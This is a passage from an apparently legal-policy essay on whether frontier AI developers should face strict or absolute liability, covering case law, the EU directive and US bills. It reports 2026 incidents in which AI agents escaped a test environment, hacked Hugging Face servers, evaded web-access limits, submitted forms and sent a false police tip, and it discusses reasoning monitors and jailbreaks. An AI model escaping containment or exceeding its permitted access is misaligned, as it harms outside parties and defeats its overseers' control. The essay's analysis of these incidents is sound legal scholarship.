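More people took up the idea after the break-in at Hugging Face. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argued that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

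Weil observes that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards that block harmful uses and allow others. But the better these safeguards work, the more of the danger reasonable care removes, and the weaker the case for calling frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. Weil's argument therefore requires that a grave risk remain despite the safeguards. That is a fair description of current models, which users continue to jailbreak, but it might not be true of later ones.

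### The incidents of 2026

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are the best available evidence on whether care is enough, though they include only what the companies' own investigations found.

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious incident. In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than in the versions its customers use. According to OpenAI, agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got out of the test environment and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They gained full control of one server and took a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Another OpenAI model copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI's own customers lost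 no data. Porcaro considered the stolen material fairly benign because it consisted of test answers, but warned that the next target could be more sensitive.

Ordinary care would probably have prevented this. OpenAI staff had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. The company already used software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI found that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test.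 The missed warning and the failure to use existing monitoring would be strong evidence in a negligence suit.

However, the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, so OpenAI could not have repaired them in advance. Also, the finding about monitoring concerns the version in use in August, when the company already knew what to look for.

Anthropic's more serious incidents had a simpler cause, a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July, after searching about 141,000 records of model activity. In August it found the fourth, which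 dated from January. A wider search of some 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Checking whether a test computer is online is an ordinary precaution, even if the outside firm that built the tests, not Anthropic, should have taken it.

The milder cases that Anthropic disclosed in October are better evidence that some risk remains despite care. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, obtaining data without the required token or fee, running commands on a server, and evading limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic assessed the real-world impact as minimal. Stanciuc reported that in one case the model sent the police a false tip.

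These cases arose during innocent work such as web searches and form-filling, according to a summary on a Korean software forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic thought that clearer instructions might have avoided some of them, but noted that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also turned off live web access in its internal evaluations. Cutting off the web is the easiest precaution and works for a test, but it is unavailable for much of what people want agents to do, such as booking flights or filling in forms.

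A court might well conclude that negligence law can deal with the more serious AI incidents. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable when a toxic liquid leaked from a railway car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that somebody's carelessness with the car had caused the leak, so the threat of negligence suits was enough to prevent such accidents. A court could reason the same way about an AI incident caused by a missed warning or a wrong setting.

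Supporters of strict liability can reasonably answer that if leading developers keep making basic mistakes, the danger may persist in practice even if perfect care would remove it. Two of the most capable companies in the industry made such mistakes within months of each other, although both had every reason to avoid embarrassment, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of the results. But the test in both Restatements concerns the risk that remains when people are careful, and the worst incidents of 2026 mainly show the results of carelessness.

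### Sellers, misuse and degrees of danger

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would apply the doctrine to AI developers even if some risk remains. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them. He cites *Burkett v Freedom Arms*, a 1985 Oregon decision that required the danger to be inherent in the activity rather than to come from improper use. The commentary to section 20 takes the same view of gun sales. A developer can therefore argue that providing a chatbot, like selling a gun, is not abnormally dangerous.

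This objection is much stronger for some activities than for others. It doesn't apply to training or internal use, where the developer sells nothing and is itself the user. Publishing a model's weights closely resembles a sale, since the developer gives up control. A closed release falls somewhere between. The customer types the request, but the model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer is arguably still carrying on the activity each time. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Under the older case law, however, this distinction could perversely give the publisher of an open-weight model a better defence than a company that keeps its model closed and can still shut it off.

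Ramakrishnan also objects that misuse often involves ordinary capabilities. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can distribute malware to many more computers. In both cases the model is a but-for cause of the harm, yet it seems absurd to make the developer pay just because its model is good at teaching or sending email.

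Supporters can avoid this result by limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that capabilities fall along a range with no obvious dividing line. Suppose one model can carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself, killing thousands of people or destroying billions of dollars of property. A second can only find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third can only find them in simple code. He sees no deep difference in kind between these abilities. The first model is just more likely to cause serious harm than the third, so its release needs more caution and a better justification. He argues that courts consider these same factors in negligence cases, and do so more openly.

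He adds that releasing even the most dangerous of the three might be justified one day. If attackers already have similar models, publishing another could help defenders more than it helps attackers. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how AI will change the balance between attackers and defenders.

The argument about degrees is weaker than he suggests. Animals also vary by degree in how dangerous they are, but the law generally holds the owner of a tiger strictly liable and not the owner of an ordinary dog, and this distinction works in practice. Negligence has the same problem, because a jury has to judge the same gradations after each accident, and the developer has no rule to consult beforehand. His point about justified releases is harder to answer, because a developer held strictly liable would pay for every injury a release caused, even if the release had prevented many more.

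### How AI compares with a chemical plant

The Indian rule was made for factories, and AI resembles a factory in some respects far more than in others. A chemical plant stores its dangerous chemicals in tanks on a known site, and any gas that escapes thins out as it spreads. A model's weights, however, are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, and an AI agent that gets online can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one next door.

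Chemical engineers can also list the valves, pressures and reactions that might cause a leak, and design against each. Weil similarly argues that regulators know how to keep nuclear plants safe, but that no regulator could yet write rules that would make frontier AI safe. Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel among the industries they studied, because the damage from an accident could exceed anyone's ability to pay for it. But they acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. This uncertainty helps a claimant show that care cannot remove the risk, but it may hurt her under section 20, which requires the risk to be foreseeable.

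A frontier AI model's many uses make it harder for a court to decide what to classify as hazardous. A chlorine plant makes chlorine and a few related products, so it makes sense to call the whole business hazardous. People may use the same AI model to plan a wedding, suggest a diagnosis and search software for weaknesses. Calling the whole model hazardous would cover much harmless activity, but singling out its dangerous uses would again require deciding how dangerous a use must be to count.

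An Indian court would probably read *Mehta*'s reference to people in or around the factory broadly, since the judges' reasons apply to any outsider who bears the risk without choosing it. Hugging Face, for example, was exposed to the risk of OpenAI's test but had no part in it. A literal reading would exclude almost everyone whom an AI model endangers, and these people, unlike those who live near a chemical plant, may not know that the hazard exists.

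On most of these points, testing a powerful model internally is more like running the chemical plant than releasing the model is. A single operator runs a limited number of tasks on a known set of computers, and the victims are strangers. But an agent that escapes can travel much further than gas leaking from a plant.

### Drawing the line by statute

Legislatures do not have to fit AI into either Restatement. Ramakrishnan accepts that they may impose strict liability on whatever capabilities they choose, in which case his objections about sellers and common usage would no longer apply. His argument about degrees would still be a reason not to, but a legislature is better placed than a court to pick a reasonable point on a gradual scale and revise it later.

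Under the EU's AI Act, as Kierans and colleagues explain, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. They can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its autonomy or its number of business users. The computation threshold determines regulatory duties rather than liability, but a liability statute could use a similar one. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will exceed it. However, computation is only a rough measure of danger, and better methods may let a later model do the same damage after much less training.

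California and New York laws refer to dangerous capabilities directly. Ramakrishnan notes that both states require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against the misuse of models that could carry out highly destructive cyberattacks. Such a standard is closer to what people fear, but the developer or a regulator has to test for the capability, and the two sides in a lawsuit could argue at length about the results.

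A statute could also impose liability without asking whether AI is hazardous. Senator Hawley told the September hearing that AI agents are "a product", and Roll Call reports that his bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A victim would not have to show that AI is abnormally dangerous, but would have to prove recklessness, which is ordinarily harder to prove than negligence. Representative Trahan's draft is much closer to the strict liability rule for dynamite, because taking care would be no defence.

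A statute could also cover only the internal testing and use of models above some threshold. Few companies do this, they are not selling anything when they do it, and an outsider is unlikely to discover what went wrong unless the company publishes an account, as OpenAI did. A court applying the Restatements might still refuse strict liability because ordinary care would have prevented the worst incidents of 2026. A legislature could impose it anyway so that victims would not have to find the missed warning themselves.

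## Which harms and defences the law and the proposed statutes cover

A statute that makes developers liable must also specify which injuries it covers and which defences developers can still raise. Existing law and the pending American bills differ widely on both, and none goes as far as *Mehta*.

### What American victims can claim now

Negligence remains the main claim for a third party harmed by a model. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over the July break-in, arguing that OpenAI should have acted on the warnings it had in May. But much of Hugging Face's loss was probably the cost of investigating and cleaning up, and a court might refuse to award damages for that because the loss is purely financial.

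The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would do little to help Hugging Face, because its intent requirement applies to victims' lawsuits as well as to prosecutions. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, who would not rely on the Act as it now stands. The attorney Elimu Kajunju disagrees, because he thinks a company can no longer claim ignorance once its agents have hacked several victims. Each incident strengthens his argument, but knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is still different from intending it to. The Act also expressly rules out civil suits over negligently designed software. The Federal Trade Commission could treat the break-ins as an unfair trade practice and fine the developer, but a fine does not compensate the victim.

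Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing in September that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", reports on the break-in would read like an indictment with a confession attached. If employees had broken into Hugging Face in the course of their work, OpenAI would have been liable in tort, however carefully it had supervised them. Because an AI agent is not an employee, Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless.

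Product liability might help some victims more, since it does not always require proof of carelessness, but it is unclear whether a model is a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, says the biggest companies take advantage of this uncertainty. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court treated the chatbot app as a product because the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim go ahead that Google was liable as a component supplier. A frontier developer whose model runs inside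 somebody else's app is in roughly the same position.

But *Garcia* is a weak precedent. The judge decided only that the case could continue, not that the app was defective, and other courts do not have to follow her. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

The defendant in *Raine v OpenAI* is itself a frontier developer. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, sued in a California state court that August. They claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI had been negligent and had failed to warn of its dangers. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that his own misuse of it had contributed. OpenAI's terms forbid users to get around the safeguards or to use the service for self-harm. Under the rule in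 *Mehta*, OpenAI could not use the misuse defence, because the exceptions that the Indian judges rejected included the victim's own fault.

Both lawsuits concern people who used a chatbot for a long time, so they offer little guidance on harm to people who never used one. Eastland found few precedents on who must pay for the damage a rogue agent does, or on how careful its developer has to be.

### The European defect rule

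The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers AI systems whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. Models already on sale remain under the 1985 directive, unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products. Free and open-source software is exempt if the supplier provides it outside a commercial activity. This exemption would probably protect a hobbyist who publishes a model's weights, but perhaps not a company that does so to win customers.

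A claimant under the directive must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A judge can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

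The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. Only human beings can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position cannot. The directive sets no ceiling on compensation. It also removes the option, which member states had under the 1985 directive, to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective items at 70 million euros or more.

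The manufacturer keeps several defences. It escapes liability if:

- it never placed the product on the market, which would excuse most accidents during internal testing;
- the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement;
- the defect probably arose after release, unless the manufacturer still controlled the relevant software or updates;
- the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect.

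Lawyers call the last of these the development-risk defence. Frontier AI developers do not fully understand their own models, but this does not by itself give them the defence, because the test is what anyone could have discovered rather than what the particular company knew. The test also covers knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so the developer of a closed model has to keep up with research after release. Member states may abolish the defence for some kinds of product.

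The directive is stricter than *Rylands* was when a third party contributes to the damage. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because a third party's act caused the damage along with the defect. If a court found a model's safeguards defective, the developer could not reduce what it owed by pointing to the criminal who got past them. But if the court found the safeguards as good as the public could expect, the developer would owe the victim nothing. The victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate her compensation, so an argument like OpenAI's in *Raine* remains available in Europe.

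The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have kept liability based on fault, but would have made evidence easier to obtain and let courts presume a link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. A claim outside the Product Liability Directive, such as a company's claim for its own losses, therefore depends mainly on each member state's law.

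### The ARCH Act's thresholds

The European rule covers ordinary products as well as dangerous ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026, covers only disasters. It classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model as an abnormally dangerous activity, so a claimant would not have to argue about the Restatement factors.

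Liability applies only if both the company and the harm qualify. The company must have conducted a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and must develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. It is ten times the figure at which EU regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities.

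The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the bill as applying the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the model, but the bill applies it to the company. Read literally, the bill makes a company that has crossed the threshold once liable for its smaller frontier models too. A company that has never crossed it would not be liable at all, even if it built an equally dangerous model with less computation.

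The bill defines a frontier model as one that can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing a catastrophe. A developer could dispute that its model is capable of causing a catastrophe before one happens, but could hardly do so after the model has caused one. The bill excludes tools built for a single, well-defined task.

The harm must reach at least one of four thresholds:

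- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property.

The infrastructure threshold is not numerical and may be the easiest to reach. At the September hearing, Senator Hawley gave the examples of agents that crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. A regional power failure would almost certainly count, but disruption at a single hospital might not. The bill also does not specify which losses a victim can recover, so a court might still apply the usual restrictions on purely financial loss to a shop that lost a week's trade in a blackout.

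The bill adds up the deaths and injuries caused by all of a developer's models over any twelve months, so they do not have to come from a single event. A popular chatbot could reach the threshold through a hundred unrelated deaths, such as suicides and deaths from bad medical advice, that nobody would ordinarily call a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan's concern about externalised benefits applies here, because the same chatbot might have prevented many more deaths in that period, and the bill gives the developer no credit for preventing them.

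If separate deaths are added together, the family of the first person to die cannot know whether their claim will qualify until ninety-nine others have died, and must then prove that the developer's models caused those deaths too. The six-year time limit, which runs from discovery of the injury, gives the family some time to wait. But the developer could settle the early cases without admitting anything, which would make the total harder to establish.

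### Just below a threshold

If an AI agent caused a chemical release that killed 99 people, injured 499 and destroyed $900 million of property, the harm would not reach any of the bill's thresholds, and the bill does not let a claimant combine them. The families would have to rely on existing law, and would probably get nothing from the developer if it had been careful and its model was not defective.

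If one more person then died in hospital, all hundred families could sue without proving fault. At an illustrative $10 million per death, the hundredth death would raise the careful developer's liability from nothing to $1 billion, even though the amount of harm is almost the same. Lowering the threshold would only change the number of deaths at which this jump occurs.

The Delhi leak behind *Mehta* killed one person and would have fallen far below the thresholds for deaths and property damage. So would all the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. In India, the danger of the activity triggers liability, regardless of the number of victims. According to the institute's summary, frontier AI development counts as ultra-hazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm. The classification therefore depends on an accident's outcome, even though luck may determine whether an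 escaped agent reaches a test database or a water plant.

Confining the rule to catastrophes avoids the absurd cases that worry Ramakrishnan, such as making a developer pay for one theft because its model is good at teaching programming. It also leaves the great majority of businesses and everyday disputes unaffected, which should make the bill easier to pass.

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would cover some of the cases below the thresholds. It would treat a frontier model as a product, even if the customer only reaches it through a software interface, and its developer as the manufacturer. That would settle the question left open after *Garcia*. The bill sets no minimum number of victims, but the claimant would have to show that the model was defective. Courts would consider whether people could realistically stop the model in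 time, whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against jailbreaking, and whether the developer had tested it reasonably before release.

A trial under this second bill could look a lot like a negligence trial, because it would raise so many questions about what was reasonable. But claimants would have better evidence, since developers would have to keep their test results and incident records for six years. The court could draw conclusions against a developer that could not produce them.

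### Autonomy and the missing defences

The ARCH Act makes a developer liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". It also bars the developer from pleading that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that it showed intelligence, understanding or intent.

Because fault is already irrelevant, the bar on pleading autonomy matters mainly for causation. In ordinary tort law, a person's free and deliberate act can break the link between an earlier wrong and the harm. A developer could argue that an agent that autonomously attacks a power grid breaks the link in the same way. Under the Act this argument fails because a model is not a legal person and cannot bear responsibility, so the people behind it remain answerable for what it does.

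The Act does not mention the old exceptions to *Rylands*: the act of a stranger, an extraordinary natural event, the victim's consent or fault, and statutory authority. Its bar on pleading the model's autonomy as a defence covers surprising conduct by the model, but not by the people who use it. The omission matters because the institute's leading example of a catastrophe is a model that helps a terrorist develop a bioweapon, and the developer's lawyers would certainly argue that the terrorist caused the deaths.

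A court would probably look to the state's common law to decide whether a developer is liable for a stranger's deliberate misuse of its model, because the Act classifies the activity as abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law". The *Restatement (Second)* keeps a defendant liable even if a natural event or a stranger's careless or reckless act sets off the harm, but the rule does not mention deliberate acts. American courts have sometimes extended liability to those too. In *Yukon Equipment v Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store in Alaska to hide their theft, and the state's supreme court ruled that the companies responsible for the store were liable for the damage. An Alaskan judge might likewise hold a developer liable if a terrorist used its frontier model to cause harm. A judge elsewhere could reasonably decide not to follow *Yukon*, on the ground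 that storing explosives is different from answering a stranger's questions.

The victim's own conduct could also reduce or bar recovery. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a person who knowingly and unreasonably exposes herself to the danger cannot recover. The *Restatement (Third)* reduces her damages in proportion to her share of responsibility, and denies strict liability to people who came into contact with the activity to benefit from it. That last rule could exclude a model's users while still protecting bystanders.

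The institute's website lists the bill under "absolute liability", but by the Indian standard its liability is strict, because some defences remain. A state that wanted the Indian rule would have to add a sentence removing them. The bill also has special rules on shared liability, open-weight models and contracts. The open-weight rule covers only reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, another limit that *Mehta* lacks.

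The Act sets no cap on damages, unlike the researcher Cristian Trout's proposal for limited liability. It also does not follow *Mehta* in making compensation rise with the size of the company. The nearest equivalent is a civil penalty that the state's attorney general can seek, which is limited to $5 million per violation unless the catastrophe involves critical infrastructure.

The Act applies whenever the model was available in the state, even if the disaster happened elsewhere and the victims had never been to the state. A developer would probably challenge this territorial reach as unconstitutional.

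### The federal bills

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for people they harm. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. The bill's definition of an AI system includes simple prediction software, so it would cover many more developers than those building frontier models.

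Much of the bill is based on fault despite its product-liability label. Its wording on developers, quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), refers to a "failure to exercise reasonable care". A claimant who alleges defective design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes two other options. She can argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill does not define, or ask the court to infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. This inference could help when nobody can identify what went wrong inside a model, but it would be difficult to say which incidents ordinarily result from defects in a new technology.

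The separate strict liability claim would spare the plaintiff from proving carelessness, but she would presumably still have to prove a defect, as in other product cases. National Law Review points out that defects are hard to identify at the time of sale in a system that keeps learning.

Under the bill, businesses that deploy AI would be liable if they substantially modified a system without permission or intentionally misused it. They could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. A developer could not argue that a danger was obvious to a user under 18. The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier, and National Law Review warns that this raises questions of fairness and due process. Reason magazine argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

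Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he is sponsoring with Senator Chris Murphy, is much narrower. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to deal with hacking by AI agents. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable for knowingly running agents that recklessly cause damage. As reported, the test for developers is closer to negligence than to the "reckless" design Hawley had spoken of before the announcement.

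OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing their ability to hack when they entered Hugging Face's servers. A lawsuit under the bill would therefore have depended on the safeguards, much as a negligence suit would.

News reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that they had. The next day LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had announced plans to introduce it. LaCasse also describes Ohm's alternative, which would let victims of hacking by an AI agent sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ohm would reserve strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI-related cyber incident.

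Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, would make a developer pay for harm by its agents even if it took reasonable care. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of the discussion draft on October 7. Wu describes the draft's stated purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue, and that purpose includes no equivalent of the ARCH Act's hundred deaths. The draft would therefore suit a victim like Hugging Face better than the ARCH Act, if it covers the kind of loss the victim suffered. It would impose strict liability. To make that liability absolute, Congress would also have to rule out the remaining defences, including the defence that a stranger deliberately used the agent to commit a crime.

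The newest draft, the SAFE AI Act, comes from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would mainly regulate AI companies, by placing government evaluators inside them. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The word "unintended" could be an important limit. An agent that escapes from a test clearly acts against its developer's intentions, but a model that follows a criminal's instructions does what its user intended, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

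Two other frontier bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, rely mainly on regulation. MONITOR would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A company sued after an approved release would probably argue that the government had authorised the release, which resembles the old defence of statutory authority. These two bills and the SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could still adopt the ARCH Act alongside them.

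Some proposals would give developers more protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed immunity for developers whose tools are used by doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. To qualify, developers would have to publish a description of the model and its main design specifications, according to PYMNTS. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, falls between her approach and Trahan's. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft would create a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, which is a negligence standard.

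None of these federal proposals is law. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### How the proposals compare with *Mehta*

None of the proposals imposes absolute liability in the Indian sense. The ARCH Act and the CLAIM Act impose strict liability. The European directive and the institute's product bill do so only once the claimant has shown a defect. The Hawley and Murphy bill and most of the AI LEAD Act are based on fault. The SAFE AI Act could be strict or fault-based, depending on what a claimant has to prove about an unintended action.

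| Measure | Standard | Harms covered | Party liable | Defences | Cap on damages | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mehta* | Absolute | Harm from an accident in a hazardous activity | The enterprise | None of the *Rylands* exceptions | None; the amount rises with the company's size | Law in India |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict, with a defect | Injury, psychological harm, private property and data | Mainly the manufacturer | Undiscoverable defect, legal compliance, later defect, victim's fault | None | Due in national law by December 9, 2026 |
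| ARCH Act | Strict | Catastrophes only | Frontier developers | Autonomy barred; the rest probably left to common law | None | Model state bill, July 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Strict, with a defect | Harm under state product law | Developers, distributors and deployers | Autonomy barred; substantial alteration by others allowed | None | Model state bill |
| AI LEAD Act | Mostly fault-based | Harm from AI products | Developers, sometimes deployers | Obvious danger, except against minors | Unclear | Introduced September 2025 |
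| AI Agent Accountability Act | Fault-based | Hacking damage and loss | Developers and operators | Reasonable safeguards; no reason to know of hacking ability | Unclear | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Strict | Harm by AI agents | Developers | Reasonable care excluded; others unclear | Unclear | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Unclear | Unintended actions against third parties | Developers | Unclear | Unclear | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

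The text of the ARCH Act is closest to *Mehta*, because it declares the activity dangerous and imposes liability regardless of the care taken. For most victims, though, the CLAIM Act would probably be closer in practice, because very few accidents reach the ARCH Act's thresholds, such as a hundred deaths. A state could combine the two approaches by adopting the ARCH Act with much lower thresholds, but this would revive the argument over which everyday harms a developer should pay for.

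Removing the exception for strangers' acts would be the most expensive change for developers, because they would have to pay when criminals and terrorists misuse their models. Removing the exception for the victim's own fault would matter more for AI than it did for factories. A family asleep beside a chemical plant does nothing to cause a leak, so excluding that defence made little difference in the Indian judges' rule. But a chatbot's user takes part in the conversation that harms him, and the parties in *Raine* already dispute how far a user is responsible for that harm. A legislature could sensibly make developers pay for the acts of strangers but still let courts consider what the user did, especially if the user was an adult who deliberately disabled the safeguards.

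## Proving causation and dividing the bill along the value chain

Absolute liability frees a victim from proving that the developer was careless, but she must still prove that its activity caused her injury. This is easier than proving causation in negligence, where she must connect her injury to the developer's carelessness. If the developer skipped safety tests and its model later gave her dangerous advice, she must show that the tests would have exposed the problem and led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Weil argues, as Ramakrishnan reports, that this will be hard to establish because AI models are opaque. Under absolute liability, she needs to connect her injury only to the model.

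The claimant still has to show that the model was a but-for cause and a proximate cause of her injury, and both are harder to show when other people act between the developer and the harm. The judges in *Mehta* refused to let an enterprise plead the act of a stranger as a defence, but they did not say whether a stranger's deliberate act can break the chain of causation. A developer could therefore revive the old defence by arguing that the stranger, not the model, caused the harm. The later ruling against the Bichhri polluters weakens that argument because it dropped the foreseeability requirement, but no stranger had intervened in that case. A legislature that wanted the full Indian rule would be wise to state expressly that a stranger's deliberate act does not break the chain.

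### A model acting during internal use

The break-in at Hugging Face is an easy case for the but-for test because it would not have happened without OpenAI's agents, and no outsider had asked them to attack anyone. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes what is evidently the same incident as a four-and-a-half-day campaign from which investigators recovered roughly 17,600 actions. A court can use such a record to trace the harm back to the developer step by step, but a victim without one may know only that somebody broke in.

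California has largely closed off the argument that an AI agent's autonomy breaks the causal chain. According to Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), the state's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. Hilbert gives a more general reason for the same result, which is that people choose the objective a model learns to pursue, the data and the conditions of use, so human decisions lie behind everything it does. He thinks only a system that replaced its objectives with ones no longer traceable to any human input would break the chain, and that no such system exists. His argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it does not settle how far responsibility should extend, because human decisions lie behind almost every accident.

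Third parties can contribute to harm even when a developer never releases its model. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards, where it encourages a psychotic man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks his brother. The attack is deliberate, but the model helped cause it, so a court could well find proximate cause. The but-for test may be harder to satisfy, since the man was already ill and might have attacked his brother anyway.

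A thief could also steal a model's weights and use them to kill people. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory storing anthrax owed a duty of care to people whom a thief might poison with it. That was a negligence case, so the plaintiff still had to prove that the laboratory's security was poor. Absolute liability would remove that burden, but the developer would be liable only if the theft did not break the causal chain.

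### A user misusing a closed model

When a customer uses a chatbot to plan a crime, a court may treat the customer's decision as a superseding cause, a later event that ends the earlier party's liability. But under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a crime does not have this effect if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. The same reasoning fits absolute liability if the risk of misuse, for example by terrorists, is one of the reasons for classifying the activity as hazardous. The developer would then remain liable when a terrorist used the model to cause harm.

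Some writers on AI would make a developer's liability for misuse depend on its safeguards. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but argues that a developer may still share liability if it negligently built a tool that was easy to exploit. Hilbert similarly asks whether the user got around reasonable safeguards. Both tests reintroduce fault through causation. A developer with good safeguards would escape liability, as it would in negligence, so absolute liability would make little difference to victims of misuse.

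The but-for question is whether the criminal could have committed the crime without the model. A court can sometimes answer this from the developer's own records. The model's contribution is fairly clear if the records show it correcting a mistake that would have ruined a novice's plan, and probably trivial if they show an expert asking for help with the wording of an email. Often the evidence will be somewhere in between, and the victim will have to rely on probabilities.

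### When the model only raises the odds

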